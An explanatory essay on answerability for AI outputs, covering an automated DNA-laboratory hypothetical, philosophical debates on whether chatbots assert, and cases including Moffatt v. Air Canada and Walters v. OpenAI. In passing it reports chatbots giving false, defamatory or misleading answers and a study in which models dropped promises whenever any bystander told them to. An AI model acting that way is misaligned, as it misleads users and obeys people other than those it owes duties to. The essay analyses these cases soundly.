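# Who must answer for an AI system's assertions when they are challenged

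## The problem: a disputed statement that no person made

Answerability is the duty to respond when a claim is challenged, by giving reasons for it, correcting it or withdrawing it. A person who makes a claim usually has this duty. AI systems and other automated tools now produce many of the statements people act on, including forensic matches, police reports, legal citations and advice to customers. When someone disputes one of these statements, it is often unclear who must answer. Philosophers have studied part of this problem in work on assertion. Lawyers know another part from the rules of evidence, which determine who must answer questions in court before a judge or jury may rely on what someone said.

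Ronald Coleman (2026), in *Human Confrontation*, an article on US constitutional law, imagines a criminal case in which machines do all the forensic work. Police have a homicide scene with three bodies and no living people. Small robots collect DNA, drones fly the samples to a laboratory, and robotic arms test them. An AI system reports a match between a crime-scene sample and a person in the criminal database. A large language model, a program that generates text in response to a prompt, then drafts the forensic report, which the prosecution offers at trial. The defence objects that the Constitution gives an accused person the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against" them. The prosecution asks in reply who there is to confront.

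Coleman calls the story a simplified extrapolation of current practice, and parts of it already exist. A DNA profile usually lists how many times short stretches of DNA repeat at chosen locations. The FBI's *Quality Assurance Standards for DNA Databasing Laboratories* (2025), which cover samples that people are legally required to give, define a "swab in – profile out" process in which a machine produces the profile without human intervention, although an analyst must still interpret and review the result. The same standards define an "Expert System" as software that interprets DNA from a single person without human involvement. Under FBI guidance (2025), laboratories in the national database system may use an approved Expert System for the analysis, the technical review or both, even on a crime-scene sample, if it contains only one person's DNA. In January 2025, Forensic Magazine's *Rapid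 DNA Evidence Coming to CODIS* reported, the FBI also agreed to let laboratories search the national database with crime-scene profiles from rapid DNA machines, starting that July. Coleman's hypothetical combines steps like these into a single process and removes the remaining human analyst.

### The people behind the report

Even a fully automated report has people behind it. In an ordinary laboratory they fill about six roles, and one person may hold several.

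The developer designs the software. For difficult samples this is often a probabilistic genotyping program, which calculates how well different combinations of contributors would explain the measured DNA signal. The developer knows the program's assumptions and usually the results of its first tests, known as developmental validation. According to NIST's *Validation Standards Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, those tests establish that the program carries out its calculations correctly. But the developer normally knows nothing about the case, such as who handled the swab or which settings the laboratory chose. There may also be more than one developer. Andrea Roth notes in *Machine Testimony* (2017), a study of machine evidence in US courts, that many programmers may have worked on the same software, and that where a system has learned its rules from data, no programmer wrote those rules.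 Developers may also keep some of what they know private. SWGDAM's *Validation Guidelines for the Use of an Expert System with Forensic Samples* (2025), from the working group that recommends changes to the FBI's standards, require the scientific principles behind such software to be public, but make an exception for legally protected information.

The validator tests the system on samples whose answers are already known. Before a laboratory uses a new method, the FBI requires it to do this for itself, using known samples and mock evidence, small and large amounts of DNA, and mixtures like those in its casework. A validator can therefore say how the system performs in general and what its limits are, such as how many contributors to a mixture it can handle. These tests cannot show whether the system was right about this defendant, because the correct answer for a real crime-scene sample is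 not known. The UK guidance *Software validation for DNA mixture interpretation* cites the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for the view that developers should not be the only people to evaluate their software. The validator may also come from outside the laboratory, since the FBI allows outside contractors to test software and allows laboratories within one organisation to share most of their validation studies.

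The operator runs the equipment on the day of the test and knows which tube went into the machine, whether the machine reported a fault, and how the control samples behaved. One common control contains no deliberately added DNA, so if the machine finds DNA in it, something has contaminated the run. An operator can do this job well without knowing why the software selected one interpretation of the data over another. In the automated laboratory, robots do this work, and the nearest human equivalent to the operator is whoever maintains them.

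The reviewer checks the result before it leaves the laboratory, and how much the reviewer knows depends on the kind of review. A technical reviewer examines whether the data support the conclusion. An administrative reviewer, as the FBI defines the task, checks the documents "for consistency with laboratory policies and for editorial correctness", and could approve a wrong match if the paperwork is in order. Even the technical reviewer works from the record and may be unable to discover that someone switched two samples before the record began. Technical work can also involve choices that the analyst has to explain. In *Analysis Interpretation of STR DNA Profiles* (2026), a laboratory that uses the genotyping program STRmix tells its analysts that interpretation is "a matter of professional judgment and expertise" and that no fixed rule can cover every situation.

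The signer of a report is often the analyst who interpreted the data, but the signature alone does not show this. A signer knows what the report says, but what else they know depends on what they did before signing, which could be anything from reading the last page to repeating the analysis.

The laboratory head is responsible for the organisation. In US DNA laboratories, a "Technical Leader", who may be a different person, has final authority over technical work. Under the FBI guidance, the Technical Leader approves each validation before the laboratory uses the method on cases. The Technical Leader can speak about procedures, training and past failures, but may never have opened the file in question, because the yearly review covers only a sample of case files.

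Together, these people could answer most questions about how the report came about. But in Coleman's laboratory, none of them concluded that the two samples match.

### Assertion, testimony and hearsay

To assert something is to claim that it is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* contrasts "There is beer in the fridge" with asking whether there is any, wishing there were some, and telling someone to put some in. Only the speaker of the first claims that there is beer in the fridge. From here on, "assertion" means a statement that a speaker puts forward as true and for which others can ask the speaker to give reasons. A sentence can also contain a claim that the speaker does not assert. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" has not asserted that it is raining. Similarly, a DNA analyst can write that the evidence is a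 million times more probable if the defendant contributed to the sample than if a stranger did, without asserting that the defendant contributed.

In everyday speech, testimony can mean almost any statement that other people rely on, but in court it means what a witness asserts in the proceedings, normally under oath. A witness who knowingly breaks this formal promise to tell the truth risks prosecution for perjury. People who object to oaths may make a solemn affirmation instead. Most witnesses report what they saw or heard. An expert witness may also give an opinion, because the court accepts that the witness's training covers matters jurors could not judge unaided. After a witness has testified for one side, the other side's lawyer cross-examines them by asking questions.

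Hearsay is a statement that someone made outside the current hearing and that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Suppose a neighbour tells a police officer that the defendant's car was outside the shop, and the officer repeats this in court to prove where the car was. The neighbour is the declarant, the person who made the statement, but the lawyer who wants to question the neighbour can question only the officer. A statement made outside the hearing is not hearsay if a party offers it for a purpose other than proving it true. In one case that the drafters of the US federal rules cite, a car maker offered customers' letters of complaint to show why it had cancelled a dealer's franchise. The letters were not hearsay because the car maker used them to show that customers had complained, not that their complaints were true.

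US federal courts generally exclude hearsay but admit a good deal of it under exceptions. The drafters' notes, reprinted in the United States Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013), explain that the exceptions exist because much evidence that nobody has tested in court may be better than much that lawyers have tested there. The notes add that a witness who agrees in court that an earlier statement was theirs and was true adopts the statement, which removes the hearsay problem.

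The right of confrontation overlaps with the hearsay rule but comes from the US Constitution. It lets criminal defendants face and question the witnesses against them, while the hearsay rule applies in civil cases too. Both developed around human speakers, and how they apply to machine output is contested.

Attestation means formally vouching for something by signature, certificate or oath, and the person who does it is an attestor. An attestor may vouch for a statement ("these samples match") or only for the process that produced it ("the laboratory followed its procedure"). The laboratory may have followed its procedure even if the samples don't match.

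### What cross-examination is supposed to expose

The drafters of the federal rules say that a witness should ideally testify under oath, in the presence of the judge or jury, and subject to cross-examination. These conditions exist because a statement can sound sincere and still mislead. Roth lists four ways this can happen, which lawyers traditionally call the hearsay dangers: insincerity, ambiguity, memory loss and misperception. Roth points out that the name is a little misleading, because the same dangers affect testimony given in court.

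A witness says, "I saw the defendant leave the shop with a bag." The witness may have misperceived the event, so the lawyer asks about the light, the distance and how long the glimpse lasted. The witness's memory may have failed or changed since. The Advisory Committee on Evidence's *Preliminary Note on Hearsay*, an early memorandum for the federal rules, raises the possibility that what the witness now has in mind is "actually something constructed since the event", perhaps after seeing the defendant's photograph in a newspaper. The words may be ambiguous, since "leave the shop" could mean coming out through the door or walking away from the window. The witness may also be lying, out of a grudge or in return for a lighter sentence. The drafters doubted that insincerity was a separate danger and thought it merely an aspect of the other three.

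A witness in the room can respond to such questions by explaining the statement, conceding a point or withdrawing the statement. Jurors can watch this, and Coleman adds that a human witness may have a guilty conscience and recant. It is less certain how often cross-examination works. In the United States Code, the drafters quote the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who called it the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but they add that not everyone may agree, and they describe its power to expose error as a "belief, or perhaps hope".

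Only part of the list applies to a machine. A DNA program has no dishonest character and does not forget as a witness does. But Roth identifies "black box dangers" that can mislead a jury in comparable ways: a machine may be designed to produce falsehoods, its output may be imprecise or ambiguous, and it may analyse an event wrongly. The word "match" in the automated report, for instance, could mean that two profiles agree at every location tested or that a score passed some threshold, and someone has to know which.

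### Three separate questions

Similar disputes arise in settings that Coleman mentions only in passing. A patient doubts a diagnostic program's report of a disease. A job applicant wants to know why a hiring program rated them unsuitable. A traveller disputes what an automated booking agent said and keeps asking for a human representative. In these disputes, as in the DNA case, three questions are easy to confuse.

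One question is whether the system itself makes a claim. "These samples match" might be the system's own assertion. It might instead be a proxy assertion, which one party or a machine produces but which counts as the assertion of another, such as the laboratory. Or it might be only a reading, like the height of mercury in a thermometer, from which people draw their own conclusions. Roth writes of machine "conveyances" and avoids "assertions" because in hearsay law an assertion requires a speaker who intends to make one.

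Another issue is which human must face questions about the output. This does not depend wholly on whether the system makes a claim, since a court could decide that a machine asserts nothing and still want a person to explain the printout. Coleman, who thinks that some machines do make assertions of the relevant kind, would have the prosecution produce the closest adequate human. The candidates are the people described above, and choosing among them also determines which questions will be answered, because the developer can explain the method but not the swab, while the operator can explain the swab but not the method.

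It is unclear whether requiring a human to sign or testify changes anything. A person who expects to defend a result in public may check it more carefully or refuse to sign, or may simply read out what the machine produced and add a name. Roth warns that expert testimony of this kind can create "a veneer of scrutiny" while the machine itself goes largely unexamined. The effect may differ between a DNA laboratory, a hospital and a hiring office. Finding out would require checking how many wrong outputs the required signers and witnesses catch.

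## Whether an AI system can make an assertion it could answer for

Whether the printed words "these samples match" are a claim depends on what a speaker does in making one. US evidence law defines a declarant as a person, so an AI system cannot be one. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can make a claim, and much of their disagreement starts from the idea that someone who asserts something takes on a duty.

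### Assertion as a commitment

Robert Brandom, a pragmatist philosopher, developed an influential version of this idea. He holds that to assert something is to commit yourself to it and accept responsibility for justifying it to others. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) explain in *The Testimony Gap* that the commitment extends to what the claim implies. Someone who claims that an object is made wholly of copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. The commitment also extends to conduct. Brandom's example is a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but does not grab a favourite toy and run. The child can say the words but does not understand what they would commit a speaker to.

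Listeners keep track of what each speaker has claimed and was entitled to claim. Brandom calls this "deontic scorekeeping", where "deontic" means concerning duties and permissions. Listeners may criticise a speaker who turns out to be wrong, or leave that speaker out of later discussions. They may also formally punish professional malpractice.

Marsili (2024) argues in *The definition of assertion* that philosophers often use the word "commitment" for two duties without distinguishing them. One is accountability, which means that if the claim turns out to be false, other people may criticise the speaker, whose reputation as a source will usually suffer. The other is discursive responsibility, which is the same thing as answerability. It is the duty to respond when someone legitimately questions whether the claim is true. A speaker can respond by giving reasons or pointing to the source they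 relied on, or can end the duty by taking the claim back.

Each duty can exist without the other. Suppose someone at a work dinner says "I bet" two absent colleagues are in bed together, knowing that both had ordinary reasons to stay away. If a listener asks "How do you know?", the speaker can reply that it was only a guess, but the others may still blame the speaker when they learn the truth. Now suppose someone agrees, for the sake of argument, to defend Jonathan Swift's satirical thesis that eating children is commendable. Opponents may demand support for every step in the argument, but nobody may blame the speaker for the false ones.

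In Marsili's definition, a speaker who makes an assertion takes on both duties and presents the claim as true. The last condition answers an objection from the philosopher Peter Pagin. A person who says "I hereby commit myself to the proposition that Socrates never existed" has accepted the duties but has not quite said that Socrates never existed.

The distinction between giving reasons for an assertion and being held responsible for it matters for AI systems because a system might be capable of only one. A chatbot can usually produce reasons when asked "How do you know?", but it is much less clear that anyone can hold it responsible for a false answer.

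### A thermometer with a button

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for anything that asserts. The first is that its outputs have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative. A language model trained only to predict the next piece of text fails this requirement, since its outputs need only be probable. Developers usually train such a model further, and it may pass if that training rewards correct or well-grounded answers.

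The other requirement is that those who deal with the speaker can sanction it. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024), which defends a different view, sets out Butlin and Viebahn's three conditions for sanction. Listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Some chatbots may meet the first two conditions, since people can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is and developers use human ratings to shape a model's behaviour. Butlin and Viebahn think current chatbots fail the third because they have no interests that losing credibility could damage. They suggest that a system would probably need to be conscious, or to care about something in itself or its surroundings, to have interests.

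They defend the third condition with an imaginary thermometer. Users press a button whenever a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Users track its accuracy and it responds to them, yet it seems odd to say that the thermometer asserts the temperature or that pressing the button punishes it.

Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer lacks more than interests. It cannot defend or explain a reading, and it does not switch between stating, asking and pretending the way a chatbot appears to. If an engineer added those abilities, they argue, people would feel less sure that it asserts nothing. That is a fair reply to the example, but a penalty still gives a speaker no motive for care if the speaker loses nothing by it, which is the reason for the third condition.

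The computational linguist Schlangen argues in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?* (2025) that a commitment that cannot have consequences for the speaker is no commitment at all. Someone who repeats a colleague's claim can normally pass a challenge back to the colleague, but someone who repeats a chatbot's claim has nobody to pass it to and is left "holding the buck". How much this matters depends on what the challenger wants. A defendant who disputes a DNA match wants reasons or a correction, and a speaker without interests could in principle supply either, though it could not offer the assurance that comes from having something to lose.

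### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady reach a stronger conclusion than Butlin and Viebahn. Their argument has four steps:

1. To assert a claim is to perform an action and to take responsibility for the claim.
2. Machines cannot bear moral responsibility for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert or testify, and their outputs alone give nobody a reason to believe or do anything.
4. A machine's output can therefore serve as a reason only where one or more people accept responsibility for it.

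Sparrow and Flenady take the first step from Brandom. For the second, they rely on wide agreement among writers on AI ethics and add a reason of their own. They argue that responsibility makes sense only for something that could feel remorse and be punished, and that people recognise remorse in faces and bodies. They ask what it would mean to say that something like a filing cabinet felt remorse. Readers who reject this reason can still accept the argument if they agree for some other reason that machines are not full moral agents.

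The third step is the contentious one, and here Sparrow and Flenady use Brandom's example of a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as they could from a photocell that responds to red light. But the parrot has not told the listener anything. It does not know that red things are coloured or that a red thing cannot also be green all over, so it has made no judgement for the listener to adopt and reason from. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the parrot's squawks.

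Unlike an ordinary parrot, a language model can state that red things are coloured, and a great deal more. Sparrow and Flenady accept this, but answer that ChatGPT cannot stop when a traffic light turns red or bear responsibility for failing to stop. Being unable to stop is a limit of one product, and Williams and Bayne had already noted that some conversational systems have bodies and can act on their surroundings. The comparison with a parrot therefore has to rest on the claim that ChatGPT cannot bear responsibility, which repeats the premise about responsibility.

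When a person vouches for a machine, its output becomes a commitment that this person may have to defend. If someone disputes the output, the person has to give reasons for trusting the machine, because "the machine said so" is an excuse and not a justification. Sparrow and Flenady call the problem a gap because there may be no suitable person to vouch for the machine. An institution that wants to use a system may declare someone responsible for its accuracy, although that person never agreed to vouch for it and could not have checked it. Sparrow and Flenady regard this as a potential injustice to that person.

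### Instruments that nobody vouches for

One objection is that people rely on instruments all the time without anyone vouching for them. A tenant reads an old thermometer on the wall and puts on a coat, although the maker may have gone out of business decades ago and the landlord may not know the thermometer is there.

Sparrow and Flenady reply that in almost every such case somebody, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator, vouched for the machine earlier, and users do not notice because it happened out of sight. They later relax the demand further, so that the person who vouches need not be able to explain the machine's workings. It may be enough for someone whose judgement is trusted by their peers to have watched the machine over time and found it reliable. The community decides who is qualified to vouch, and may consider membership of a professional body or a record of sound judgement.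 It can also change its mind, as later judges can revise a precedent.

This reply accounts for the thermometer but weakens the thesis. If a user's own observation is enough, then the tenant who has compared the thermometer with the weather for a month vouches for it. The requirement that a human accept responsibility then comes close to the truism that somebody has to judge whether evidence is good, which is equally true of footprints and tree rings. And if a reliable squawk supports an inference, so does a reliable output, which contradicts Sparrow and Flenady's claim that the output would be "evidentially worthless" without a human to vouch for it. A narrower and more useful point remains, which is that nobody has a duty to respond when an unvouched output is wrong.

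A clock is an indicator, while a person who tells someone the time is an informant. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, suggests that language models may be indicators, like clocks. Almotahari is answering a challenge from the philosophers Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes the same announcement over the same loudspeaker, even though passengers learn the same thing either way.

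Almotahari argues that people normally pass on knowledge by cooperating. A cooperative speaker considers the listener's goal and tries to get things right for that listener, which Almotahari calls discursive respect. In a joint activity, anyone who receives this respect ought to return it. Almotahari claims that people do not owe language models this respect, so the models cannot have been showing it, and without it they cannot pass on knowledge as assertion does. Anyone who takes the models' moral standing seriously will dispute that claim, which is the weak point of the argument. Almotahari also admits to using "assertion" in a narrow sense, partly by choice.

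Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) also compares chatbots with scientific instruments. Mallory argues that a chatbot's outputs have no literal meaning, but that users treat them as meaningful in a kind of make-believe and can still learn about the world from them. Williams and Bayne object that this treats chatbots like pocket calculators and misses a real difference between the two.

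### Speaking for someone else

If a machine cannot take on a speaker's duties, it may still speak for a person or organisation that can. Philip Nickel proposed this in 2013 with the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. The daughter talks to the shopkeeper, but the father is responsible for what she says. A machine's proxy assertion would work the same way, with a person or organisation in the father's place. Williams and Bayne discuss two later versions. Green and Michel describe a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever the system issues. Arora's account is broad enough to cover talking clocks and thermometers. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that a German court has rejected the defence that a company's chatbot is a third party.

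One problem Williams and Bayne raise is that a general-purpose chatbot often has no obvious principal, meaning the person or body it speaks for. When a student asks one about the French Revolution, no human has written or endorsed the answer.

The other problem, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn, is that a proxy may have to do more than relay someone else's assertion. When a spokesperson reads out a prepared statement, only the employer makes the assertion. A spokesperson who takes questions has to work out what the employer would say. On Butlin and Viebahn's analysis, that spokesperson also makes assertions about what the employer believes, and listeners can sanction the spokesperson for getting this wrong. A chatbot that composes new answers resembles the spokesperson who takes questions, so it needs the abilities of an ordinary speaker. The proxy account was attractive because it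 didn't require those abilities.

Both problems are less serious in a setting like the automated DNA laboratory. The laboratory chooses to issue reports under its own name, so it is an obvious principal. It can also announce in advance that it will answer for whatever the system writes. A challenger would then have somebody to question, even if philosophers never agreed on who made the assertion.

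### A debt to the listener

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that owners cannot always take over a chatbot's commitments in this way. Löhr starts from the fact that speakers have duties to particular people. Someone who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays owes it to that friend, not to the public, to have good reason for saying so. A user who gets a false answer from a chatbot therefore looks for whoever owes them an explanation.

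Löhr tests the proxy account on Alexa 2.0, an imaginary household assistant whose manual warns that it may need a year to adapt to its owner. If the owner orders chocolate and gets socks, Amazon owes the apology because it made the sale. Amazon must also answer for racist remarks by the device. But suppose Alexa wrongly says that the sun is shining, or fails to turn on the oven at six as the owner asked, and technicians find no defect. The device is still learning, as the manual warned, and nobody at the company chose the sentence or could have predicted it. Löhr concludes that the owner has no complaint against Amazon for that particular mistake.

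If the company does not owe the owner an answer and the chatbot cannot owe one, nobody does. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. One response is to deny that chatbots speak, but Löhr thinks this would leave people with no language for describing what chatbots do. The other, which Löhr finds more attractive, is to widen the notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots.

Löhr's case for excusing the company depends heavily on the imaginary manual. A buyer who accepted a year of mistakes has arguably given up the right to complain about each one, but a defendant has not agreed to accept a forensic laboratory's mistakes. Löhr also excuses the company because it lacked control and foresight. Those are reasons to withhold blame, but the duty to respond does not require foresight, since a company can withdraw a false statement it could not have predicted once a user points out the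 mistake. Löhr's stronger argument is that the company may be unable to give reasons for the statement, because its staff can check whether the program works but not why it produced that sentence.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested whether language models keep track of whom they owe. In a simulated workplace chat, an agent had made a promise to one person, and only that person had the right to release it. Smaller models kept promises after the right person had released them. Larger models, and models that reasoned before answering, dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all models revived a released promise when a bystander asked. Combining an explicit rule about who may release a promise with a ledger kept by the agent fixed these faults. The workplace was synthetic and its conversations were scripted, but the result suggests that engineers can supply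 the bookkeeping Löhr describes, though it does not show that the agent owes anyone anything.

### A chatbot that takes it back

In one of Löhr's sample conversations, a chatbot says a film starts at eight, the user later complains that it did not, and the chatbot apologises. Marsili counts withdrawing a claim as a proper response to a challenge, so a chatbot that retracts when corrected seems to do what an answerable speaker should. Williams and Bayne find that advanced chatbots defend and explain their statements, avoid blatant contradiction and retract errors to an impressive degree, though far from perfectly.

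Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that a chatbot can offer only a rote apology, because it is not the kind of moral agent that could make a real one. But a retraction need not be an apology, and a user who asks when a film starts needs only the correct time. It matters more that the retraction depends on the facts. If a chatbot would retract a true statement under the same pressure, the user learns nothing when it retracts a false one. The retraction may also reach only one user, while the same model keeps giving another user the wrong time. Schlangen lists this confusion between a model and its many instances among the differences between chatbots and persons.

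Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters", which have only some of the features of a speaker, or have them only in part. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" The toddler only partly understands words and other people's minds, and isn't harmed in any robust sense by losing credibility, but few people would class the toddler with a thermometer. As evidence that models have something like beliefs, they cite an experiment by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found patterns of activity inside two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and vice versa.

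Green and Michel hold that no one can partly promise or partly assert something. That seems too strict for children, who are still learning to assert things. But the duty to answer for an assertion is harder to divide than the ability to make one. If a defendant asks who will answer for a DNA match, it helps little to say that the AI system will partly answer for it.

Later work has looked for requirements of assertion that AI systems might not meet. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested 12 language models on Moore's paradox, which concerns sentences such as "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining". Such a sentence could be true, yet nobody can properly assert it. The models mostly recognised that these sentences were odd. They followed a norm of assertion as speakers but did not use it as listeners, and their written reasoning suggested that they were recalling a rule about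 such sentences rather than working out what asserting one would require of the speaker. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a model's outputs lead people to keep score in Brandom's sense, but that the model itself keeps no score.

*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) denies that language models can even partly succeed in making assertions. It argues that they cannot learn or understand causal relations, that attributing thoughts to other people requires a causal theory of their minds, and that a system without such a theory cannot perform speech acts. The argument depends on its first premise, which is a sweeping claim about what a fast-changing technology can do.

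### An agent with a record

The hardest case for the sceptics is an agent that keeps one identity for years and has a reputation to lose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes how this could work. Each agent's reputation would be attached to a digital identity that it could not transfer. Other agents would refuse to serve a sanctioned agent, or risk sanctions themselves. The sanctioned agent would also lose access to the most desirable underlying models, and others might have permission to seize its assets.

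Such an agent could easily meet Butlin and Viebahn's first two conditions. Meeting the third would depend on whether the restrictions were bad for the agent or only stopped it from working. If it pursued long-term goals that needed money and partners, one could argue that it cared about something in its environment, which Butlin and Viebahn suggest as one of two ways to have interests. Retraining is less plausible as a sanction than restriction because it looks much like recalibrating the thermometer. The retrained system may also no longer be the one that made the false statement, which would leave nobody to bear the penalty.

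Sparrow and Flenady would not accept the agent even then. They link punishment to suffering and distinguish it from rehabilitation, and a record of refused transactions would not show that the agent suffered. Schlangen considers a simpler case, in which users abandon a named model or developers retrain it after bad answers, and finds "some semblance of accountability, but only in aggregate". The model's standing falls, but the person who relied on one false answer gets nothing. An operator might also escape a bad record by starting a new agent, so *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes that new agents inherit their creators' reputation. That proposal still relies on the people or companies behind the agent.

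### More than one kind of assertion

In the talk *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili declines to choose a single definition of assertion. Theories of assertion set different requirements, and machine outputs meet them to different degrees, which would explain why people feel both that chatbots can assert and that they cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides these theories into descriptive accounts, which define assertion without appeal to norms, and normative accounts, which make norms essential to it. A chatbot that presents a sentence as true does well on some descriptive accounts. It does worst on accounts that require a commitment. Schlangen claims only that the case against chatbot assertion works on normative accounts.

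Marsili's pluralism explains the conflicting intuitions well, but it does not make the theories interchangeable in a dispute. The relevant sense of assertion there is the one that includes a duty to respond, so a company cannot show that its chatbot is answerable by pointing out that it asserts things in some less demanding sense. The positions on whether chatbots can assert in the relevant sense are closer than they look, since Williams and Bayne give chatbots only a partial place among speakers, and Löhr has to widen the notion of responsibility to apply it to them.

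*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (2026) proposes that a system should make an unqualified claim only when it has a warrant that others can challenge, regardless of its confidence. A defendant could then challenge the warrant for a DNA match without first proving that the machine had asserted anything, but someone would still have to receive the challenge and act on it.

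## Answerability told apart from liability, authorship and explanation

People who dispute an AI system's statement can sometimes go to a court or tribunal, which may order a company to pay them or to remove the statement. Neither remedy necessarily makes anyone answer for the statement. Liability is the legal duty to bear the consequences of a harm, usually by paying for it. Authorship determines who gets the credit and the blame for a text. An explanation describes how an output arose. Any of the three can exist where nobody has a duty to respond to a challenge, though people easily mistake them for answerability.

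### Accounting to a forum

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, describes accountability as a relation between an agent and a forum, the person or body to which the agent must account. The forum can demand information about what the agent did, discuss it with the agent and impose a sanction. Kun's example is Magna Carta, the 1215 agreement under which English barons chose twenty-five from among themselves to hold the king to his promises. Four of the twenty-five could bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, and the full group could use force if he refused.

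Answerability is broader than Marsili's accountability, which covers only criticism for a false claim. It is closest to Kun's demand for information and discussion, but it also requires a speaker to correct or withdraw a claim they cannot support. Kun treats correction as a later step, in which developers update the system to improve its future behaviour. A developer could do that without correcting the original statement.

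Kun writes that "if there is no sanction, then there is no accountability". Answerability does not require a sanction, because a duty can exist even if nobody can enforce it. A scientist ought to respond to a colleague who finds an error in a paper, even if no journal would punish silence. Kun also observes that writers on accountable AI often consider only the request for information and the response, and leave out the discussion. But a company can hand over documents and still avoid every follow-up question.

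Someone can be liable without answering. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud in a sale of crypto tokens. A court ruled that the sale broke registration rules but left the fraud question for trial. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) recounts that Grybniak then accepted a judgment that included a $100,000 penalty, without admitting or denying the allegations. Conversely, a newspaper that prints the wrong date for a battle owes its readers a correction, even though the mistake harmed nobody.

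A dead historian is still the author of a book but can no longer defend it. A government minister may have to defend a report that civil servants wrote. An outside researcher may explain why a chatbot invents court cases without owing anything to the people it misled, and a shop can withdraw a wrong price from its website without knowing how the price got there.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's reply, a customer who had already travelled could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same website where the policy excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at full price and applied for a partial refund but did not get one.

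Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot in February 2023. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt then took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

According to the tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers interpreted this argument as suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers replied that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from an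 ordinary page or a chatbot.

Moffatt won by showing negligent misrepresentation, which means roughly that a business carelessly gave a customer false information and the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, although the airline had provided no information about what kind of chatbot it was. The tribunal could therefore hold the airline liable without anyone explaining how the false reply arose. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. It did not require the airline to change the chatbot.

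Nobody had to defend the chatbot's statement, because the airline's representative had conceded a year earlier that it was misleading. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site, but Rivers noted that the airline gave no reason why customers should check one part of its website against another. The airline's formal response denied "each and every" allegation, which Rivers called boilerplate. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, so Moffatt could not question anyone from the airline in person.

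Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers inferred that any evidence it had would not have helped its case, and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 for each flight. Kun mentions an argument by the scholar Lindberg that the only kind of sanction that belongs to accountability is a penalty for failing to respond or responding inadequately. On that view, Rivers held Air Canada accountable by drawing this inference, while the damages were a separate matter of liability.

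### Defamation suits over AI statements

To defame someone is to tell other people something false that harms that person's reputation. A defamation suit seems more likely than a refund claim to make a company defend what its system produced. But a company can also win by showing that nobody would have believed the statement, or that nobody responsible for it was at fault.

Mark Walters, a US radio host, sued OpenAI over a summary written by ChatGPT. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and the summary falsely said that Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that Riehl, who already knew about the lawsuit, established within an hour and a half that the summary was untrue. On 19 May 2025 a Georgia court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial.

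Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* describes how the company tried to avoid having its outputs count as statements of fact, partly by suggesting that "probabilistic" outputs never really do. The court's reasoning, as excerpted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog, was narrower. It held that a reasonable user in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact without checking it. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, he had seen OpenAI's warnings, and the lawsuit he asked about was more recent than the model's information. An analysis of the case by AEI, a US think tank, quotes OpenAI's terms as saying "You must evaluate Output for accuracy," which makes the user responsible for checking. Goldman's blog points out that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, there is no point in bringing these suits.

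Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew the system would make false statements. The court answered that such a rule would prevent a developer from operating a language model at all, however much care it took. An expert for OpenAI testified that the company had worked hard to reduce errors, and Walters did not contest this. The expert therefore vouched for OpenAI's process, but nobody had to defend what ChatGPT said about Walters. Walters conceded that the statement had caused no actual damages, and he had not made the retraction request required for a punitive damages claim.

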